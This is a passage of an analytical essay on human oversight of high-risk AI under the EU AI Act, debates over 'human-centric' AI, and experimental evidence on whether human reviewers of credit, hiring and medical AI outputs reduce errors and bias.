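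Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but a bank that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law automatically fulfils this duty. This avoids duplicate paperwork but creates a risk for applicants, because those rules exist largely to keep banks sound, and a bad loan threatens a bank's soundness much more than a wrongful refusal does. A bank could have excellent controls against lending too freely and still neglect the reliable people it turned away. The special treatment covers only monitoring, so the bank must still assign competent overseers.

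### Detection, time and staffing

Article 14 requires effective oversight but provides no measure of it. Suppose that in one month 100 applicants who would have repaid get scores low enough for a refusal. One officer approves 20 of them, and also approves 10 low-scoring applicants who later default. Another approves 60 of them, along with 90 who default. The second officer approves three times as many reliable applicants, but only the first makes fewer mistakes overall than the system would alone. Someone who cares mainly about the applicants' rights might prefer the second officer, though the bank would not. The Act does not specify which of them oversees the system effectively, or whether to compare them with the system alone or with an officer working without it.

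It does not mention the overseer's time either. Imagine a bank that receives 600 low-scoring applications a day and has two officers to review them. Working eight hours without breaks, they have an average of 96 seconds for each file. If a proper review takes six minutes, the bank needs eight officers. It would still be six short even if its software and training gave the officers all five abilities.

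It is uncertain who would answer for that shortage. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a commentary for legal practitioners, observes that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is much less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI systems. Suppose the vendor's instructions require a trained officer to review each refusal but don't say for how long. The vendor has specified a measure and the bank has assigned an officer. When the officer misses the hospital stay, a regulator could argue that 96 seconds is not "necessary support". The bank would reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. The regulator could also argue to the vendor that nobody can effectively oversee a system that refuses people at this rate, but the vendor did not choose the number of officers.

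The regulator's case would be much easier if the instructions specified six minutes per file, because the bank must follow them. But vendors have little reason to include such a figure, because software that needs eight officers looks expensive next to a rival product whose instructions require only "appropriate review".

### Turning Article 14 into questions

One way to make such duties firmer is to break them into questions that someone must answer with evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, did this for hiring, together with software developers and compliance staff at a partner bank. Their toolkit turns the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, Articles 9 to 15, into a checklist with guiding questions for the provider. One of these seven articles covers human oversight.

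The system they have in mind uses a general-purpose language model made by another company. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form a computer can compare, scores the candidates and ranks them in a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

This sequence shows why questions about oversight have to cover the steps before the final decision. Suppose the first step misreads a two-column CV and loses five years of work experience. The candidate gets a low score and never reaches the shortlist. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist has full authority to override the ranking, but won't see this application and so has no reason to intervene. An auditor would find it nearly impossible to check whether the recruiter can "exercise effective oversight" here, but could confirm in a few minutes whether the recruiter can open the applications below the cut-off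 and see what the system extracted from them.

Punzi and colleagues intend the guiding questions to prompt critical reflection and to help a provider collect evidence of compliance. The questions do not set a pass mark, and the paper leaves an empirical and quantitative evaluation of the toolkit to future work. A provider could therefore document its answers carefully and still not know how often recruiters catch bad rankings.

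They also identify a problem that better questions cannot solve. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance, but the maker of the language model may hold much of the necessary information and can keep it secret. If the builder doesn't know where the model tends to fail, it cannot tell the recruiter, who then cannot "properly understand" the system's limits as Article 14 requires. Punzi and colleagues warn that deployers may therefore struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. A loan officer would be in the same position if the bank's vendor had built its credit score on someone else's model.

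AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, has also published a practical guide to Article 14. The guide and the toolkit can help a careful provider, but neither has the legal weight of a European standard.

### Late standards and a new timetable

Technical standards are supposed to settle much of what Article 14 leaves open. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, and its *General FAQ* lists human oversight as one of them. A standard becomes harmonised once the EU's Official Journal cites it, and authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

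The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. Its table of contents lists subjects that Article 14 leaves out, including the time available to react, overseer overload and tests for automation bias. The draft treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has a clause on keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of one another. If the final version sets firm requirements on workload, a regulator will have a much stronger argument against the bank with two officers.

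The first harmonised standard under the Act covers the provider's quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. To speed up the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final formal vote on a draft after a positive public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version of the standard, so a valid objection may not affect the first version.

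These bodies will in effect decide much of what oversight means, and outsiders cannot easily follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this issue with the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The missing standards also delayed the law. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

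Some applicants will wait longer than that. If a system is on the market or in use before the new date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 14 or Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline. How long a bank stays exempt may depend on whether regulators treat the regular retraining of a credit score on new borrowers as a significant change.

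The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. It had yet to publish guidelines on compliance when it released its draft on the classification of high-risk systems in May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Forty-one oversight policies

Other governments have made similar demands, usually in less detail. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public sector algorithms. Twenty-three were proposed or adopted laws, eight were policy guidance, and the other ten concerned American tools that estimate risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted the documents by the main principle each relies on.

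Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known example, and countries including Kenya, Brazil and South Africa have passed similar laws. Green regards this as the least demanding approach. Many of these laws let a person request human intervention after an automated decision.

Fourteen documents, including all ten on the American risk tools, stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the impact on people is high. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that helps child welfare staff choose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and the county emphasises that supervisors have "full discretion" over these choices. The developer of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, wrote that staff should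 override the tool's result where appropriate.

Only seven documents require "meaningful" human input, including the 2019 Guidelines, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and a Washington State law on facial recognition. Of the 23 laws and bills in the survey, two take this approach, which is the most demanding, and 20 take the least demanding one. These figures should not be read as worldwide shares, because Green gathered the documents through searches, academic literature and news reports, and included the American tools because they were controversial. Still, the stricter language in his collection appeared mostly in guidance, which is easier to ignore than law.

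None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green extracts three components from them. Human decision-makers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, which requires competence and authority. They must understand how it operates and reaches its results. They must also consider all the information relevant to the decision and not depend on the algorithm.

The final Article 14 covers the first two fairly well, since an overseer must be able to override the system, understand it and interpret its output. It is weaker on the third. An overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article contains no duty to consider all the relevant information. A bank could train its officers, warn them about over-reliance and give them an override button, yet show them only the score and the factors behind it. An officer might then never have to read the letter about the hospital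 stay. The European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR do contain such a duty and would count against the bank.

Green himself argues that people cannot reliably do what any of the three approaches expects of them, and that oversight policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

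## Human-centric design and what it asks of a system

Oversight rules apply once a system exists, while human-centric design concerns earlier choices, such as what a bank wants from a credit score and whose needs the developers study before they build it. Guidelines use "human-centric design" for at least three things, and a system can have one without the others.

### Purpose, method and control

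In its broadest sense, human-centric design concerns what AI is for. In the glossary of its 2019 Guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI describes a human-centric approach as one that tries to put human values at the centre whenever people build, use or monitor AI. The approach relies on respect for fundamental rights, which the group grounds in human dignity. Under this definition, developers and users should also consider nature and the other creatures in "the human ecosystem". According to Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's research centre later compared policy glossaries and chose this definition as the most useful. The AI Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI in its first article but doesn't define "human-centric".

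The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains its AI Principles, lists "human-centred values" that organisations and people who develop or operate AI should respect, including equality, freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, fairness, social justice and labour rights. The list is more concrete than the Guidelines' definition, but it does not rank the values. A bank that asks for medical records to understand some missed payments, for example, may treat the applicant more fairly but give them less privacy. The OECD presents human agency and oversight as safeguards that serve these values, so on that reading a bank with excellent oversight still has to show that its lending is fair.

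The international standard ISO 9241-210 defines human-centred design as a way of developing interactive systems that aims to make them "usable and useful" by focusing on users and their needs and by applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability. Designers study how people work, specify what they need, build a version, test it and repeat. For example, they might notice that bank officers miss a warning because it appears below the edge of the screen, and move it.

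In *Human-centricity in AI governance* (2023), Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues argue that policymakers adapted this concept to public governance without working out what had to change. They advise against reading the Guidelines as referring to user-centred design, because serving the common good is a much larger aim than making a screen easy to use.

The third meaning is that humans keep control. The Guidelines' principle of human autonomy calls for human-centric design that leaves "meaningful opportunity for human choice", then turns directly to human oversight. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and leading advocate of human-centred AI, argues that designers can combine high levels of automation with high levels of human control. For example, a credit scoring system could do all the calculation while officers set its limits and reverse any result they disagree with.

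### Three loan systems

DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI* describes the approach as having "different, interconnected meanings". These meanings are less closely connected than that suggests, as an example with three imaginary lenders can show.

The first lender uses a system that decides small loans without a loan officer. Before refusing applicants, the system prompts them to explain any missed payments, accepts a letter from a hospital and shows what would change the decision. It refuses four of every 100 applicants who would repay.

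The second lender designs its system around its officers. After months of interviews, the developers replace six screens with one that shows the score in large type and fills in the refusal letter automatically. Officers like the system and can override any score. But the hospital letter is now behind a tab that few officers open, and the lender refuses nine of every 100 reliable applicants.

The third lender studies applicants closely to find out which wording makes people accept a loan at twice the usual interest rate. An employee approves every offer.

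| Lender | Serves applicants well | Designers studied the users | A human controls each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lender | Yes | Yes, the applicants | No |
| Officer-centred lender | No | Yes, the officers | Yes |
| High-interest lender | No | Yes, the applicants | Yes |

The example doesn't show that automation is better. If the automatic system's questions don't cover an applicant's situation, nobody is there to notice. In the EU, the lender would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to use such a system. But the second and third lenders could both advertise human-centred design and human control, and an applicant couldn't tell from either claim how well the lender treats people.

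### Which humans are at the centre

The ISO definition focuses on users. The officer uses the second lender's system and the applicant does not, so a design team could follow the definition without speaking to anyone the bank has refused. A note in the standard also covers other people a system affects, but the focus remains on users. The OECD's text includes the applicant more clearly. It treats everyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder, and it recommends providing information that would enable people to challenge an output that harms them.

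Sigfrids and colleagues want designers and governments to consider the perspectives of communities and society as well as the user's. The district where employers closed shows why this might matter. Each low score there may be accurate, but if every lender refuses loans because of these scores, shops that depend on credit may close, more residents may lose their jobs, and next year's scores may be lower still. Interviews with officers would not reveal this, and even a careful review of each application could miss it, because the harm builds across applications.

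Sigfrids and colleagues therefore want affected communities and citizens to take part in decisions about AI, and expect this to make the decisions more legitimate. *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human‑centered AI* (2025) supports a similar shift, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who understood human existence as essentially political. A bank that asks residents to test its application form treats them as users, and would treat them as citizens only if it also gave them some say in whether it may score people by district. Giving them that say would strengthen the bank's claim to decide, but a panel of twelve residents cannot consent for everyone else, and a majority might favour a rule that harms a minority.

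The Guidelines also describe AI as "in the service of humanity", which is the broadest account of whom AI should serve and the hardest to apply. A bank could argue that accurate scores benefit humanity by making credit cheaper for millions of people, even if it wrongly refuses one applicant. Fundamental rights limit that argument because they belong to individuals. Sigfrids and colleagues object that human rights are only a minimum and don't amount to human flourishing. This is a fair criticism of a policy that promises flourishing, but a refused applicant first needs those basic rights protected.

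### Five assumptions about human-centred AI

Critics raise many objections to human-centric AI, but only some concern fairness or legitimacy. One way to identify those is to ask whether correcting the fault a critic points to would make the bank's refusal fairer or strengthen its right to decide.

One critique uses Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to challenge five assumptions it finds in 20 texts on human-centred AI. Foucault, a French philosopher, argued that "man", as a being who both studies and is studied, is an invention of roughly the last two centuries and might disappear again.

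The assumption most relevant to the loan case is that more human control over AI reduces harmful bias. Advocates of human-centred AI trace bias to the data people produce, the choices developers make and the way people interpret results. According to the critique, it is therefore inconsistent for them to prescribe more human involvement. That does not follow, because people can also correct human errors, as when a second reader catches spelling mistakes the writer missed. A loan officer who did not choose the training data might notice a pattern the developers overlooked, or might add a prejudice of their own. Evidence about reviewers is needed to establish which happens more often.

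The critique's better argument is that harmful bias often results from sorting people into categories at all, and more control wouldn't stop the sorting. The score groups the applicant who was in hospital with everyone else who missed three payments, and an officer who reviews the score starts from that grouping. However, a lender can't avoid sorting people. Officers without a score still separate likely payers from unlikely ones, using vaguer categories that are harder to inspect. The argument is therefore a reason to ask which categories a bank may use, and the answer affects how its errors fall on different groups.

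The critique disputes two more assumptions, that humans are not at the centre of AI development now and that they should be. Against the first, it argues that people already build AI for human purposes and that nobody describes their own work as "machine-centred". It adds that anyone who calls some values more human than others needs a fixed idea of human nature, and people have often used such ideas to treat other cultures as inferior. Against the second, it describes human-centredness as a Western, rationalist ideology, even when supporters present it as a way to decolonise AI.

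The point about machine-centred design applies well to lending. A bank that refuses reliable applicants to save on staff does so for people, probably its owners, and not for its software. The conflict that matters for fairness is between groups of people, and a demand to put "humans" at the centre does not settle which group should give way.

The other two assumptions are that merging human and artificial abilities is desirable, and that AI continues a steady path of human progress. The critique's objections are that people who refuse to merge with AI might come to count for less, and that history includes breaks and reversals. Refusal could become a question of fairness if, say, a bank favoured loan applications that an AI assistant had polished over ones that people wrote themselves. Whether human progress is steady has no bearing on whether the bank should grant a particular loan.

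### Animals and the environment

Other critics ask what a human-centred approach leaves out. In moral philosophy, anthropocentrism is the view that humans have more moral value in their own right than anything else. On the strong version, only humans have such value, so animals and ecosystems matter only as far as they matter to people. On the moderate version, nonhumans also matter for their own sake, but less than humans do.

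In *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023) reviewed 146 standards published between 2011 and 2021 to see whether "human-centred" AI implies anthropocentrism. They classed 27 percent as human-centred because these used that term or an equivalent. All 146 expressed concern for humans, and 26 percent also expressed concern for nonhumans.

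About 71 percent of the standards had a set of core principles. Of these, 69 percent included a principle about benefiting or respecting humans, and 20 percent had one that covered nonhumans. In their discussion, however, Rigley and colleagues give the 69 percent as a share of all the standards. Human-centred standards were more likely than the others to leave nonhumans out of their core principles, and none of them had a principle about nonhumans alone. A standard from the German university Hochschule der Medien, which was not in the human-centred group, had a principle that digitisation should help conserve natural resources.

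Rigley and colleagues conclude that most human-centred standards fit strong anthropocentrism, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. A company that promises to respect human rights has not denied that animals matter, and it may have had no reason to mention them. The type of publisher could also explain part of the pattern. Private companies were among those that used human-centred language most and included nonhumans least often, while professional associations did the opposite. Companies might like the phrase and, for separate reasons, prefer not to make promises about the environment.

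The distinction between strong and moderate anthropocentrism still matters in practice. If a delivery drone frightens birds away from their nests, this is a problem under strong anthropocentrism only if people lose something by it. Under the moderate view, the harm to the birds also counts, but a large enough benefit to people can outweigh it. Rigley and colleagues would prefer standards that draw on environmental ethics, and some such standards might ban the drone.

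Policymakers have partly addressed this criticism. The OECD's 2024 revision added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability, and Krištofík notes that EU lawmakers added "environmental protection" to Article 1 of the AI Act late in the process.

A system's environmental impact, though, is mostly separate from whether it treats a loan applicant fairly. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant and give identical explanations, but one bank's system uses ten times as much electricity. That is a good reason to prefer the other system, but it doesn't make the refusal less fair. Environmental impact can raise a question of fairness for people elsewhere, such as those in a town where a data centre uses scarce water.

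### The split between human and machine

Krištofík himself objects that EU policy defines the human in opposition to the machine and then tries to protect the human from it. He writes from critical posthumanism, a school of thought that questions the sharp lines Western law draws between humans and everything else. He also quotes Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who belonged to the High-Level Expert Group, as calling the human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true".

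Krištofík instead proposes an "ontocentric" approach, which treats people, technology and the environment as parts of one network and values each without a fixed ranking. He would keep the AI Act but interpret it differently. Under his reading, Article 14 would require more than having one person approve outputs at a single point. Developers would have to be open about the system, monitoring would continue throughout its use, and many people in the network would share an understanding of how it works.

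This is a convincing description of lending. The vendor chose the data, the bank set the threshold, a designer decided what the officer would see, and the officer pressed the button, so it makes little sense to ask whether a human or a machine refused the loan. Krištofík also cites a study by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella in which accountability improved when courts built AI fully into their work and stopped treating it as an outside tool.

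None of this requires giving a credit score moral value. A safety engineer with conventional views about people and machines could recommend the same monitoring and openness. The old distinction also helps the applicant, because a score cannot answer a letter or pay compensation. Krištofík replies that his approach would protect human values better, since it would protect the networks people depend on, but he supports this with theory and offers little evidence that applicants would be better off.

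His argument is stronger when he asks who counts as the "human" in "human-centric". The theorists he draws on argue that Western law is based on a standard person, a rational man who owns property. A bank's standard borrower might similarly have a steady salary, one address and a long credit history. A system designed for that borrower could work badly for a recent migrant or for someone returning to work after years of caring for a parent. This is a complaint about outcome fairness, and the bank can act on it without accepting posthumanism, by comparing its error rates across such groups.

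### Moral emotions

In *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026), Battaglia accepts that ethics should be human-centred but argues that the European approach cannot make it human-centred in the right way. She starts from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson observed that we hold people responsible through emotions such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which belong to relationships where each side expects something of the other. He contrasted this with an "objective" attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage or treat.

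Battaglia then argues that the European approach derives obligations from fundamental rights and from the authority of those who enact them. People can know what such a rule requires without having any motive to care. The approach is also hard to extend beyond humans, so animals, the environment and future generations become extra items on a list. She would rather base human-centredness on care and responsibility. On her account, humans have a special position because they can control their actions and answer for them, which gives them duties towards others but no claim to supremacy.

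A bank officer who takes the objective attitude sees the applicant as a 12 percent chance of default. If the officer instead sees someone who could reasonably resent a careless refusal, the officer has a reason to ask about the missed payments and to explain the decision. Asking and explaining would improve procedural fairness, and on some views would also show respect for the applicant's dignity.

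But Battaglia's claim that the European approach is structurally unable to accommodate moral emotions seems too strong. Rights law doesn't prevent an officer from feeling responsible for an applicant. It also protects applicants whose officer feels nothing, which is one of the main reasons to have it. Emotions can be unfair too. If an officer sympathises more easily with people of their own age and background, following those feelings would help some applicants at the expense of others with equally good reasons for missing a payment. Care might make a good officer better, but a bank can't rely on it to treat people equally.

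### A human standpoint and a human subject

Much of the criticism assumes that putting humans at the centre means that only humans matter. The philosopher Ermelinda Rodilosso rejects this assumption by distinguishing human-centredness from anthropocentrism. In her view, human-centredness is a fact about our standpoint, since people can only understand the world, and make decisions about technology, from a human position. Anthropocentrism is a moral claim about whose interests count. A biologist can study bats only with human senses and concepts, but may still conclude that their suffering matters for its own sake.

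This reply answers anyone who infers anthropocentrism from the word "human-centred" alone. It is a weaker defence of the 2019 Guidelines, which go beyond taking a standpoint and say that human beings have a "unique and inalienable moral status". Even that statement is compatible with moderate anthropocentrism, because other beings could have a different moral status of their own. Rodilosso still thinks the term can do harm. She warns that some ways of defining the human marginalise women, Black people, queer people, people with disabilities and people on low incomes. This danger would remain even if everyone agreed that animals matter.

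A legal reply is also possible, that rights law needs a human subject. Someone must hold the right, notice that the bank has violated it and bring a complaint. The GDPR gives rights to living people, and a loan applicant can use them, unlike an ecosystem or a credit score. Battaglia herself ties human rights to humans as moral subjects, although she sees this as a limitation.

The reply explains why the law on automated decisions concentrates on people, but it does not prove that only humans can have rights. Companies have legal rights, and in 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, with human representatives to act on its behalf. The law needs people to exercise a right, but they can do so for something that isn't human. Protecting a river this way would not weaken the refused applicant's right to contest an automated refusal.

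## Can a human reviewer make unfair decisions fair?

Some of a bank's credit scores will be wrong, whatever their purpose, and the usual safeguard is an officer who checks them. Corrêa and colleagues give three arguments connecting human oversight with fairness, the first being that reviewers can correct errors and bias. In their example, AI systems at border control search airline passenger records for possible criminals, and police officers review the results before deciding whom to investigate. They acknowledge that a reviewer may rely too much on the system, run out of time or know too little to challenge it, but they still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. This assumes that a reviewer can do no harm, but reviewers also overturn correct results and bring in their own preferences.

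### The argument in five premises

Human review can make decisions fairer only if the system's unfair treatment of a person is visible in that person's case, and the reviewer notices it and has the time and authority to act. Overrides also have to improve results on balance, and the reviewer's judgment has to be fairer than the system's where the two differ.

The EDPS TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which defines meaningful oversight by whether it improves decisions, discusses twelve common assumptions that EDPS considers flawed. Ten of them support one of these premises.

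| Premise | At the bank | Assumptions that EDPS considers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness shows in single cases | A wrongly refused applicant's file looks wrong | Oversight can make up for a system's defects |
| The reviewer notices it | The officer sees that the missed payments date from a hospital stay | Automation does not influence human judgment; explanations improve oversight; systems hand unusual cases to humans |
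| The reviewer can act | The officer has time to read the hospital's letter and may approve the loan | Reviewers have the authority to decide; they have workable ways to override; they are able to do the task |
| Overrides improve results | Most of the officer's overrides are right | Humans and machines work better together; reviewers know what to do |
| The reviewer's judgment is fairer | The officer does not favour applicants of a certain age or background | Reviewers have fitting intentions |

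The other two assumptions are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that no decision is automated if a human supervises it. EDPS illustrates the assumptions with real failures, such as a fatal crash and a faulty benefits system. These cases show that an assumption can be false, but not how often. The assumptions also don't have to hold every time for oversight to help. A loan officer who misses many errors can still make lending fairer, as long as they correct more errors than they introduce.

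### When overrides add more errors than they remove

Suppose the bank's system produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. The officer catches 40 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 60. The officer also overturns 5 percent of the 900 right ones, which adds 45 new errors. The bank ends up with 105 errors, five more than it would have had without the review.

The general condition needs three quantities. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects) and *f* the false override rate (the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns). Review removes a share *d·e* of all outputs from the errors and adds a share *f·(1 − e)*. It therefore reduces the number of errors only if

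*d·e > f·(1 − e)*

The left side is the rate of correct overrides and the right side is the rate of mistaken ones, so the condition holds when more than half of the overrides are correct. In the example, the officer overrode 85 outputs, and 40 of those overrides were correct.

**This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate.** If only 1 percent of the outputs are wrong, the 1,000 outputs contain ten errors, and an officer with a 40 percent detection rate corrects four. To reduce the total number of errors, the officer can overturn at most three of the 990 correct outputs, so the false override rate *f* has to stay below about 0.4 percent. The limit is 4.4 percent when the system is wrong in a tenth of cases, and 10 percent when it is wrong in a fifth. An officer with a 4 percent false override rate would slightly improve on a system that is wrong a tenth of the time. If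 the bank then bought the more accurate system, the same officer would correct four errors and add about 40.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which a refused applicant might dispute. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all refusals. The officer's 40 correct overrides then give loans to people who will repay, and the 45 mistaken ones give loans to people who will default. Anyone who considers a wrongful refusal at least 1.125 times as bad as a bad loan has no reason to remove the officer. The result also depends on where the errors are. If 60 of the 100 errors fall among 200 borderline files and the officer reads only those, the officer corrects 24 errors and adds seven, which reduces the total to 83 even though the officer's detection and false override rates are the same as before.

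A reviewer can reduce errors without making the results fairer. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 local applicants and 50 recent migrants, and the officer never overrides a correct decision. If the officer recognises local people's circumstances more easily, they might correct 30 of the local applicants' refusals and five of the migrants'. Total errors fall from 100 to 65, but 45 migrants are still wrongly refused, compared with 20 local applicants, whereas the system alone treated the two groups equally badly.

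### Unfairness that no single file shows

The arithmetic applies only if a reviewer could in principle recognise each wrong output. Some unfairness exists only as a pattern across many decisions. Suppose the system approves 60 percent of men and 48 percent of women, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. An officer opens the file of a woman the system refused and finds a score just below the cut-off, a short employment history and two missed payments. The system has also refused some men with similar files. The officer has no reason to think this refusal, or the next one, is wrong.

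An officer who sees 20 men's and 20 women's applications in a day would find that the system had approved, on average, about twelve of the men and nine or ten of the women. A gap that small is easy to put down to chance, and on roughly one day in six, chance would even give the women more approvals than the men. Across 1,000 applications from each group, the gap would be about 120 approvals, which would be obvious, but only to someone who counted them. A difference in approval rates doesn't by itself prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in how likely they are to repay. But the bank can't investigate the difference until it knows about it, and reading single files more carefully won't reveal it.

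EDPS similarly objects to treating reviewers as a safety net for defective systems, because flawed algorithms often produce subtle problems that even well-trained users miss. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. According to EDPS, the system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many of the doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. EDPS also warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect a human to find its faults later.

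### Passing on a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested what reviewers do when each decision looks acceptable and bias is visible only across many decisions. They analysed 1,526 rounds of résumé screening by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were similarly qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so no single round looked suspicious.

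Without AI recommendations, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When a simulated AI system recommended candidates, they followed its bias closely. For high-status jobs, one version favoured white candidates about 74 percent of the time, a rate based on tests of real language models, and participants chose mostly white candidates about 75 percent of the time. Another version favoured the other group equally strongly, and the participants' figure fell to 25 percent. When the system recommended only white candidates for these jobs, the figure rose to 90 percent, and when it recommended none, it fell to 9 percent. (These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.)

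Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

The design may exaggerate how readily a recruiter would follow such a system. Because four candidates were almost equally good, the recommendation was one of the few things that separated them, and participants could follow it without choosing a worse candidate. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. On the other hand, the researchers left out the 15 percent of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so the results describe the more attentive reviewers. A biased tie-break between equally good candidates can also do harm without anyone noticing.

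*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an earlier experiment with professionals, run by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to measure each person's actual performance as an employee and as a borrower. That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals chose between these applicants in twelve pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

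Some professionals decided without AI. Others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told these professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one, but the grades still influenced their choices. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither gender, and those with the generic system discriminated against women. The generic system also led professionals to discriminate against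 Italian applicants, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned more by following either system every time. Their scepticism didn't make the results fair, because they discounted good and bad advice alike. To filter out bias, a reviewer has to reject the biased part of the advice and keep the rest.

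Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a bank. The generic system correctly predicted 92 percent of lending results, compared with 85 percent for the fair one, so the professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic system. They also saw only the information that the AI system used, and could not phone an applicant or read a letter about a hospital stay. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers resist a system's bias, but not whether they can add facts that the system lacks.

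The professionals in the experiment also brought their own preferences to the decision. Before choosing, 60 percent said they preferred German applicants, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people from their own country. These preferences affected their choices equally whether they had a fair system, a discriminatory one or none. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

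Green cites studies of court decisions in several parts of the United States in which judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the tools widened racial gaps in detention.

The résumé study is evidence against this premise, since its participants treated the groups equally when they decided without AI. They were fairer than the biased system until they saw its recommendations. Choosing a fair-minded officer is therefore not enough, because an officer who reads the score first may judge differently than they would have without it.

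### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The most direct experiments on automation bias come from medicine, because researchers there can establish the right answer and then give doctors a wrong one. One strict measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from a 2012 review, counts only cases in which a person first answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the system's output. This excludes errors the person would have made anyway.

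The best-known older experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

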